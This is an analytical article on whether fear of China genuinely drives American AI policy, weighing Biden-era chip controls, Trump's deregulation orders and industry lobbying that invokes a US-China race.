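# Does fear of China drive AI policy? The evidence for and against the race argument

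## What the race argument says and how to test a motive

The race argument is the claim that a country or company must develop artificial intelligence (AI) quickly, and accept fewer limits on it, because a rival will otherwise develop it first. In American politics the rival is nearly always China. Officials in Washington and executives of AI companies have used the argument to support chip bans, public spending, data-centre construction and the removal of safety rules. Critics respond that these officials and executives already wanted such policies and that China is a convenient way to win support for them.

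Speakers mean different things by "there". Some mean a lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Others mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most cognitive work, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) connects the most intense form of the rivalry to a belief that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world. The terms have become harder to follow since President Trump began to call AI in general "super intelligence".

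The main events up to November 2026 are these:

- July 2017: China's government announces an AI plan whose aims, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), include global leadership in the technology by 2030.
- March 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had created, warns that China could surpass the United States within a decade, as reported in Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).
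- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download and that performs close to the leading American systems.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which, as Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, notes, treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security.
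- May 2026: Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in Beijing and charter joint boards on trade and investment, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
- September 2026: In Washington the two leaders agree to set up a channel for AI incidents, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- November 2026: In Shenzhen they agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

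### The argument step by step

Speakers seldom spell the argument out in full. Its complete form has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI gives great economic and military power to whoever leads in it.
2. China is trying to lead.
3. China would use a lead badly.
4. Limits on AI at home slow the United States down.
5. Therefore the limits should be few.

Premise 1 has a mild and a strong form. The mild form, which appears in the White House's web summary of its *AI Action Plan*, is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits. The strong form is that AI offers a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who doubts the strong form because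 Chinese laboratories follow closely enough to reach superintelligence soon after American ones. Roggeveen himself thinks the word "race" fits only if AI is a weapon that eclipses even nuclear arms and the two countries are in a struggle for survival like the Second World War, where coming second could have been fatal. In a contest more like the Cold War, second place might matter much less.

Premise 2 is ambiguous in the same way. A government can aim to lead the AI industry without trying to be the first to build superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on the second goal. Citing the 2017 plan as proof of a race to superintelligence therefore confuses the two goals.

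Speakers usually support premise 3 by pointing to the character of the Chinese state. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that some authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their militaries and surveillance. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Premise 4 appears most plainly in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order against state AI laws. In it, Trump wrote that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The July 2025 plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a similar line about a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape".

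Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on further assumptions. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article hostile to the argument, identifies two besides premise 4: that a lead won by deregulating will last, and that the security gained from speed exceeds the security lost with the safeguards. An essay titled *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points to another, the common claim that China would race whatever the United States did. If that claim is false, the race is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and Chinese retaliation as snowballing in this way. If Rhodium's analysts are right, premise 2 is true partly because American officials act on it.

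Policies with the same "race" label depend on different parts of the argument. Export controls, for example, make sense on the first three premises alone. These rules ban the sale of listed goods, such as advanced chips, to a given country or require a licence for it.

| Policy | Premises it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer safety rules; federal action against state AI laws | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | A lead that lasts, and gains from speed that exceed the added risk |
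| Export controls on chips | 1, 2 and 3 | Chips that China cannot soon replace |
| Public spending on AI | 1 and 2 | Private investment too small or misdirected for the purpose |
| Selling American AI abroad | 1 in its mild form, and 2 | Foreign buyers who would otherwise choose Chinese products |
| Refusing to slow down together with China | 1, 2 and 3 | A belief that China would cheat, or that the lead is worth more than a deal |

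Only the policies in the first row need premise 4. A person can fear China intensely and still want strict rules at home, perhaps because a stolen or malfunctioning model would also help China. The Trump administration moved some way in that direction. Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes the order he signed on June 2, 2026 as a shift toward federal oversight. Some measures presented as part of the race need none of the premises. CSIS's *Experts React* (2025) says the three orders Trump signed with the Action Plan cover infrastructure, the spread of American AI abroad, and ideological bias in AI models. The order on ideological bias has no obvious connection to China.

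### Drivers, frames and sincerity

A driver is a consideration without which the decision would have been different. A frame is a way of presenting a decision that makes it acceptable, whether or not it caused the decision. In the December 2025 order, Trump first declared the country to be "in a race with adversaries" and then complained that fifty sets of state rules burden companies, that some state laws force ideological bias into models, and that some reach beyond state borders. None of these complaints concerns a foreign rival. The race may have moved him to act on them, or it may have been the most acceptable way to present them, and the text is compatible with both.

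In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the narrative of a race from an actual race and assessed the risks of each, though they acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected some real changes in strategy. To study motive, we need to find out whether the fear of China is sincere, whether it is accurate, and whether it changes what people do. The accuracy of the fear does not determine whether it affects policy.

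Fear of China may or may not be sincere, and it may or may not decide a policy, which makes four possible cases. Biden administration officials told journalists that their fear was sincere and drove their decisions. According to Axios reporting quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they calculated "every move, every risk" to keep China from getting ahead. If that account is right, the October 2022 chip controls are an example. Sincere fear can also fail to decide a policy. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of Washington's national security experts when the Trump administration chose to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, within days of proclaiming a race in its late-July AI plan.

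Examples of insincere arguments have to be conditional, because we can't reliably tell what the speakers believe. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and supporters ran advertisements, quoted in Lawfare, warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The House passed the measure, but Congress did not enact it. If those supporters privately thought state laws were irrelevant to China, their argument was insincere and, on that occasion, ineffective.

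In the remaining combination, the argument is insincere but works by persuading someone else. A lobbyist who does not believe that state laws help China might tell an official that they do, and the official might believe it and act. The lobbyist is using fear of China as a frame, but it drives the official's decision. A historian who asks only whether a single motive was sincere will get the case wrong. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues something like this, and describes technology companies promoting the race story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Even strong evidence that the companies profit from the story does little to show whether the officials who heard it believed it. Officials also differ among themselves. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent had to play down his own stated differences with Commerce Secretary Howard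 Lutnick over chip restrictions, so the administration may have several motives.

### Five tests of motive

The most informative evidence of a motive is usually a decision in which the actor gives up something it values. A government that blocks chip sales gives up export income and the goodwill of a powerful industry, while an AI company that asks regulators to leave it alone for the sake of national security gives up nothing. Such a sacrifice shows that the actor strongly wanted something, but it does not identify what. Chip controls might also appeal to officials who want more manufacturing at home, and much of the loss falls on the chipmakers, not on the people who write the rule. Acting without a sacrifice does not prove bad faith, because if the race argument were sound, deregulation would be the right policy even though the industry also wants it.

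Another test is whether decisions change in response to news about China. Abiri cites a measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, before the July 2025 plan. In September 2026 Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and still ruled out any slowing. The conclusion stayed the same although the stated gap had grown, which is what one would expect if the race were a way of presenting the policy rather than the motive for it. But someone who believes in the race could reply that the US should hurry when the gap is narrow and protect its lead when the gap is wide. The test is therefore useful only when someone has said beforehand which news should change which policy. It can also mislead about sincerity, because an official who reacts to an exaggerated briefing is responding honestly to bad information.

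Another test of motive is whether people stick to the argument when it works against their interests. A chip company that invokes China to oppose domestic regulation should, by the same premises, accept limits on its own sales to China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 in favour of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals"; the test is whether he supports slowing rivals where that would restrict Meta as well. There is good reason to suspect speakers who drop the argument in such cases, but some may have an innocent explanation. An official might license some chip sales because he thinks Chinese dependence on American hardware preserves the lead, in which case he shares the hawks' fear but disagrees with them about means. Even self-serving inconsistency does not prove conscious deceit, since people sincerely come to believe convenient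 things.

Private statements can help show whether officials believe what they say in public. Axios journalists reported that, whatever Biden officials said in public, every background conversation came back to China. This is evidence that the fear was more than a slogan for voters, but it is weaker than it looks. An official who briefs a journalist on background expects the substance to be published, and the report appeared on January 18, 2025, when the same officials were about to leave office and had a record to defend. Diaries, internal memoranda and testimony under oath would be better evidence, but they are mostly unavailable for recent decisions. Even the result of a summit can be hard to establish. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the Shenzhen understanding on military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks. Even a candid private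 statement is evidence only of belief, since the speaker may have feared China but decided on other grounds.

The last test, whether other interests alone would have produced the same decision, comes closest to the definition of a driver. This test applies to the 2021 commission, which asked for more public money for AI. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and its fifteen members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Horvitz and Andrew Moore of Google abstained from two chapters over perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. For deregulation, the other interests predate the China argument. Abiri notes that platform companies had long argued against regulation on grounds of competitive necessity, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*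 dates the industry's use of a US-China arms race for this purpose to the mid-2010s.

An official's fear of China may be real even if another interest would have been enough to produce the same decision. He might, for example, both fear China and want to please donors in the AI industry, when either motive alone would have led him to strike down the same state law. By the strict definition, neither motive is a driver, because he would still have acted if he had only the other. To separate the two, one has to find decisions where fear of China would favor a policy that the donors would hate.

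## The case that fear of China is a real motive

Those who think fear of China is a real motive argue that the officials who shaped American AI policy after 2021 believed China might gain a dangerous lead, and would have made different decisions without that belief. Their best evidence comes from President Biden's national security staff, who cut off chip sales worth a great deal to American companies and have since explained their reasons at length.

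### What Biden's officials said

The broadest testimony comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column that draws on background conversations with Biden's senior officials. The officials said they also worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in private they ranked China far above all of these. According to Axios, this was why the administration restricted Chinese firms' access to advanced chips and the machines needed to make them. The column also says that nothing else mattered, but this is the journalists' paraphrase of what officials "basically said", so it is weak evidence of how the officials ranked their aims.

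A phone call from Jake Sullivan, three days before he left office as Biden's national security adviser, prompted the column. Sullivan feared both that AI would lead to catastrophe and that China would prevail. He wanted the United States to stay ahead, but also wanted Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI, as governments had done for nuclear weapons. At a White House briefing earlier that week, a reporter had asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. He replied that China and Russia would be easy answers and named the speed of AI's advance instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

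Sullivan had talked about China in public for years, so it is easy to exaggerate the contrast between what officials said in private and in public. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes a "Sullivan doctrine" of staying several generations ahead of China in semiconductors and AI. In a speech in September 2022, a month before the chip controls, Sullivan went further and called for as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.

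Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a more detailed account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He said he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that AI would matter greatly in international affairs. In those years researchers worked out scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. In the summer of 2020 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He joined the White House in 2021 with a few colleagues who agreed, while most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and later Ukraine. They had the controls in place a month before ChatGPT came out.

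The order of events is good evidence that Buchanan was sincere, because in 2020 he had no policy to defend and AI was not yet a popular enough cause to help his career much. It is weaker evidence of his superiors' motives. Buchanan credits Sullivan with giving the group "a lot of rope", which suggests that a few convinced specialists supplied the policy and senior officials allowed it. By his account, fear of China was also not the only consideration. He wanted the most aggressive controls possible and did not get all of them because, he says, someone in Sullivan's position has to balance other concerns.

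### From fast progress to lasting dominance

The most intense fear of China rests on the beliefs that AGI is imminent, that it will arrive suddenly, and that whoever has it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to Transformer, these beliefs spread among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT. The last belief depends heavily on the other two. If AGI is decades away, a lead today matters little. If it arrives gradually, the country in second place has time to catch up at each stage, so a lead of a few months can become permanent only if progress is very fast at the crucial moment.

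In March 2025 Buchanan told Ezra Klein, who hosts a podcast for the *New York Times*, that AGI would bring great economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and that American leadership was therefore fundamental to national security. He thought AGI might be only a few years away and would probably arrive during Trump's second term, according to a summary in the Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, disputed that AGI was so close, but Buchanan's fear could be sincere even if his timeline was wrong.

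Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the fullest version of the argument in June 2024 in a long essay called "Situational Awareness". The computing power used to train leading models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing roughly threefold a year. If both trends continued, he argued, models able to do the work of an AI researcher were plausible by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies of such a model to do AI research, which might compress ten years of progress in algorithms into one year or less, resulting in superintelligence.

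Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could, within a few years, open a gap in military technology like the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few of its own soldiers. With a gap that large, he argued, even a short lead might decide a conflict. American laboratories were ahead when he wrote, but he thought their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms and the models themselves. He also thought China could build power plants for data centres much faster than the United States. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "[wake] up to AGI", so his argument did not depend on China already racing.

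He also argued that a lead makes safety easier, because a country two years ahead can stop for a few months to fix a dangerous model, which a country only two months ahead may feel unable to do. Someone who accepts this can support racing now as a way to allow caution later.

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a strategy for using such a lead. He saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he suggested an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly, secure its own supply of chips and deny or delay its rivals' access to them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported its aims, until even its adversaries found it better to join than to resist. Amodei credited the idea to a draft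 by an author at RAND, a research institute that advises the American government. Despite his fear of China, he called on the industry in September 2026 to slow its pace.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, recommended that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to acquire AGI. It asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority for supplies. The recommendation shows how far the fear had spread among people who study China for Congress. It is weak evidence of what a president would sacrifice, because the commission can only advise and its members risked little by asking for so much.

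### Fear of China without AGI

Many American officials fear a Chinese lead in AI even though they don't expect AGI soon. In 2021, before short timelines became common in Washington, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, it asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on the export of chipmaking equipment. All of these except the export controls would bring money or customers to companies like those whose executives sat on the commission. The controls are therefore the best evidence among these recommendations that the commission's members feared China enough to accept losses for an American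 industry, though mostly for firms other than their own.

Buchanan says that the chip controls did not depend on AGI either. The administration justified them by pointing to China's use of advanced chips for nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Most senior officials seem to have become interested in AGI only after ChatGPT, when the first controls were already in force. It would be wrong, then, to attribute the October 2022 decision to an administration-wide fear of a race to AGI. But Buchanan's small group already expected AI to improve quickly as computing power grew, and an official who feared both a race to AGI and China's weapons and codebreaking would have had good reason to emphasize the latter, because that threat was easier to prove.

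Buchanan is also "deathly afraid" that American companies will invent the best AI and a foreign military will learn to use it first, which could happen even if China does not lead in research. He points out that the British and French had tanks in the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use them and overran much of Europe in the Second. He therefore treats building the best models, winning foreign markets and using AI for national security as separate contests, of which the United States could win the first but lose the last.

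Vice President JD Vance expressed this fear in May 2025 on "Interesting Times", the podcast of *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (Catholic World Report, *In new interview, JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views*, 2025). Douthat asked whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. In the same interview, he predicted that AI would mostly make workers more productive rather than replace them, which suggests he did not expect AGI soon.

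Vance's uncertainty is some evidence that his concern about China was real, because a politician who wanted only a slogan against regulation could have ruled out a pause. Vance treated the matter as open and named China as the obstacle, though his answer didn't commit him to a policy. Blaze Media's *Full pedal to the metal* reports that he later told the radio host Glenn Beck that the United States was ahead but that keeping its dominance was critical, above all for military defence.

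Other members of the Trump administration openly reject the belief that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, when he was Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on the American technology stack, meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that a country can sell together. Sullivan had heard a similar argument from Marc Andreessen, who told him that a national security adviser should care whether the world's AI ran on "American rails", and Sullivan told Axios this was "a very fair point". Fear of losing foreign markets can be as sincere as fear of superintelligence, but it gives people much less reason to treat every month of delay as an emergency.

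### Why fear a country that is behind

People who fear losing an AI race to China often concede that China is behind, and whether it is even racing remains in dispute. They argue that waiting for certainty would be reckless because hurrying unnecessarily would only waste money and sacrifice some caution, while holding back could let China gain a decisive lead that the United States might never get another chance to prevent.

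The reasoning can be written as a calculation. Let p be the chance that China will gain such a lead unless the United States hurries, L the loss if that happens, and H the harm from hurrying. Assume for simplicity that hurrying removes the danger. Hurrying is then worthwhile when p × L is greater than H, or equivalently when p is greater than H/L. If Chinese dominance would do fifty times as much harm as hurrying, any chance above 2 percent is enough. An official who reasons this way can believe that China will probably fail and still favour a crash programme.

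But hurrying may also make an AI accident more likely. If it adds a chance a of an accident as bad as Chinese dominance, hurrying is worthwhile only if p is greater than C/L + a. If a is 3 percent, the threshold rises from 2 to 5 percent. Anyone who takes a small chance of disaster from Beijing seriously must also take seriously a small chance of disaster from an American laboratory. The figures here are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either chance.

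Aschenbrenner replies that a large lead makes an accident less likely because the leader has room to slow down near the end. This is true only if the leader does slow down. Buchanan makes a similar point about computing power: a lead over China gives the United States time, but if it does not use that time, "we get zero points". This reasoning supports moving fast early and being willing to stop later, so politicians who oppose slowing down at any stage cannot use it to defend their position.

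People who hold this view also argue that intentions can change faster than capacity. China's leaders could decide to pursue AGI at a single meeting, whereas chip factories, power plants and data centres take years to build. Defence planners therefore tend to give more weight to what a rival could do than to what it says it wants. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI, while the five-year plan of March 2026 refers cautiously to exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads the cautious wording as a lack of commitment. A worried planner could reply that the government can adopt bolder wording a year later.

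No Chinese statement could reassure a planner who judges China by its capacity, so his fear might be reasonable and still look to outsiders like a fixed excuse. To show otherwise, he would have to respond to news about capacity, for example by relaxing some policies if China fell far behind in chips and electricity.

The original Manhattan Project is the obvious precedent. Refugee scientists pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one. They did not need proof that Germany would succeed, because letting Germany get the bomb first would have been far worse than building one unnecessarily. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the government continued the project for other reasons. Fear of a rival had been a real motive at the start, although it was exaggerated. Even sincere testimony about why a programme began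 may therefore be weak evidence of why it continues.

### How far to trust the testimony

Sullivan and Buchanan both spoke to persuade. Sullivan called Axios himself to deliver a warning to the country and the next administration. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* describes Buchanan as trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone else who will listen that transformative AI may come before the end of the decade. People who sincerely believed these warnings would also want to spread them, so we cannot tell from the interviews alone whether either official was frightened. Buchanan's 2020 article is better evidence.

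Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in his argument. Soon after publishing his essay, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. His essay had called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China, so the policy he recommended would also raise the value of the fund's investments. His defenders can say that he bet on his own forecast. The bet is good evidence that he expects AI to grow quickly, but almost no evidence about whether he fears China, because the same investments would pay off if American companies built the data centres purely for profit.

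Amodei's motives are harder to judge. He has called for tighter chip controls and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. He also has a commercial reason to want the controls, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But he has explained in detail why a lead matters and what democracies should do with it, including sharing the benefits with other countries. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would not have needed to explain how democracies should use their lead.

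Another difficulty is that a donor's priorities may have helped put these specialists in government, even if they believed everything they said. Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, another architect of the chip controls, both came to the White House from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the centre and paid for fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from the same foundation, argues that this network shaped the administration's thinking.

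Their defenders reply that every government chooses advisers for their views, and that a foundation with no chips to sell is unlikely to be making a sales pitch. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of profiteering, though the foundation had once given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Officials' fear is no less real because a donor helped them into office, and it can still drive their decisions.

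Sullivan's conduct since leaving office is also some evidence that he is sincere. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) argues that neither country can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers. He had made the same call for cooperation in January 2025, and he has kept to it although it suits neither the opponents of regulation nor those who want no dealings with Beijing. The costly controls of October 2022 are still better evidence of the officials' fear.

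## The case that the China threat is a way to sell other aims

Critics say the race argument often comes from technology companies, investors and defence contractors that already wanted public money and light regulation, and learned that Washington would grant more of both if they mentioned China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that everyone in the capital knows the trick: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

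Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, has developed this view in two papers. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he returned to the race rhetoric he had warned about in his 2018 paper with Cave. In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), he, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim tried to establish who had spread the story of a race with China and what they wanted from it. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 paper as unpublished.

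### Why the critics call the race a fiction

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a long statement of the argument, apparently from *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. According to the statement, a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West and differ in important respects from how people in China describe their own AI development. On this view, Western speakers increasingly use the story to justify progress at all costs, including policies that favour AI companies over the rest of society. Many of the most prominent speakers stand to gain from it through investments, looser rules or political influence. The statement concludes that the race to AGI that does exist is among companies, most of them based in the United States.

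This argument combines two claims, that the story of a China threat is false and that people tell it for gain, and neither proves the other. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the race a "convenient fiction that marshals money and minds", arguing that AI advances spread quickly and that America's allies would never simply switch to Chinese suppliers. Those are reasons to think a lead matters little, but they do not show that anyone made up the story to raise money.

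Ó hÉigeartaigh's position is narrower than his title suggests. In an essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI strategy, accept that some rivalry between the two countries is inevitable for now and deny only that China is racing to AGI. They also repeat reports that the Biden administration built its chip controls partly to secure an AGI lead over China. By their account, then, those officials acted on a mistaken belief. They accuse only American companies of opportunism, which cite Chinese AGI when they ask for energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data.

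Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the fiction is dangerous partly because it could come true. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one of the meetings said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence about decisions in Beijing, but it suggests how American talk of a race could weaken people in China who want their country to be careful.

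### Who spread the story

Lu's Transformer article presents much of the material in *When the Chips Are Down*. It draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions, press reports, political donations, officials' earlier careers and interviews with China specialists. This evidence can show who made the argument, when, and what they asked for, but not what Congress or a president would have done if nobody had made it.

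Lu's account begins with China's AI plan of July 2017. Soon afterwards the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. By 2018 technology companies were citing China to resist regulation. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI, in years when both won defence contracts. But the government also used China to persuade companies, as when Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned of its ambitions in 2019 while asking technology companies to work with the military.

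He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, give officials an even larger role. They reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that the idea of a new cold war over AI spread largely because government officials and policy commentators came to see AI, which has both civilian and military uses, as a key to national security. If that is right, the companies exploited a fear they did not create alone.

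It is often hard to tell government officials from industry representatives. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, published an earlier version of the critics' case in 2023. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which closed on October 1, 2021. That month Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private body with the same leadership and stated goals. The project called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore". According to AI Now, such bodies turned the race from an occasional talking point into an institution and encouraged policymakers to treat the companies as national assets.

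The best evidence in Lu's account comes from the change of administration in 2025. Biden's officials had cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, and Trump's officials also cited the race while reversing much of the policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that R1 showed the president had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". But Trump's staff must have prepared the revocation before R1 came out, so R1 gave Sacks a good way to defend a decision Trump had already made, though Trump may have had China in mind earlier.

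Two administrations have cited fear of China for opposite policies, so that fear alone cannot have produced either policy, though it could still have been necessary to both. Biden's officials, many of whom came to expect AGI soon, had reason to cut off China's supply of chips, while officials who expect slower progress may prefer to sell American technology everywhere.

Lu attributes the reversal partly to the companies and investors close to each administration. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who also holds a senior technology post, came from Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. These ties show who had access, but they are weaker evidence that anyone changed his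 mind, because venture capitalists who join the government usually formed their opinions before they arrived.

### What companies asked for

Transformer and the AI Now Institute between them record most of the cases below, and Abiri quotes the OpenAI submission directly.

| Year | Who | Warning about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China has launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
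| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | American companies will fall behind Chinese competitors | Fewer restrictions in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2019 | Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook | China will not break up its own technology companies | No break-up of American ones |
| 2021 | CCIA, a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook and others | Antitrust bills would help foreign rivals | Defeat of the bills |
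| 2022 | US Chamber of Commerce | The US is in a global race with China to lead in AI | Changes to, or defeat of, a federal privacy bill |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a bill to require safety tests |
| 2025 | Scale AI | America must win "the AI War" | A five-point plan for the new president |
| 2025 | OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the US by 2030 | Data centres, government purchases of AI, weaker copyright limits |
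| 2025 | American Edge Project, which Meta funds | State AI laws would let China "surge ahead" | No patchwork of state laws |
| 2025 | Leading the Future | Some policies would help China gain "global AI superiority" | The election of candidates who favour AI development |

Nearly every speaker in the table had a commercial reason to want the policy whether or not China was a threat. Facebook would have opposed a breakup even without a Chinese rival, and a company that trains models on copyrighted work would want weaker copyright limits anyway. By the last of the five tests of motive, then, China probably did not drive what these companies wanted. The table doesn't show whether China drove what officials gave them.

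Zuckerberg's case is unusual because we can see his preparation. In April 2018 he testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of a strategic and competitive threat from Chinese technology companies, although two years earlier he had gone jogging through Tiananmen Square to win favour in Beijing. An Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes, which included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook. The notes show that Facebook had prepared China as a defence against antitrust law, though Zuckerberg may also have believed the argument.

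The reported conversation between Altman and American intelligence officials in 2017 looks more like deception. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Altman told them about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major Chinese investment in such a project. But the official was inferring Altman's motive, and Altman may have been passing on a rumour he believed. The story is also evidence that the tactic can fail, because at least one of the people it was meant to frighten came to distrust it.

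OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan is easier to check because it is public. Transformer counts more than thirty mentions of China and says that the company invoked it in every policy proposal. Abiri quotes similar language from Anthropic, on China's efforts to build powerful AI with military uses, and from Google, on a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would determine. But a count measures emphasis, and all these companies were writing for an administration that already talked about dominance, so the mentions of China may reveal less about what OpenAI's executives feared than about what the company thought the White House wanted to hear.

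Companies also took the argument directly to politicians and the public. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* linking to a letter about the danger of falling behind China. The American Edge Project ran advertisements on Facebook and television. In 2026 its chief executive, Doug Kelly, claimed that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated push to turn Americans against data centres. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who made much the same case as Kelly during the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, warning that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down".

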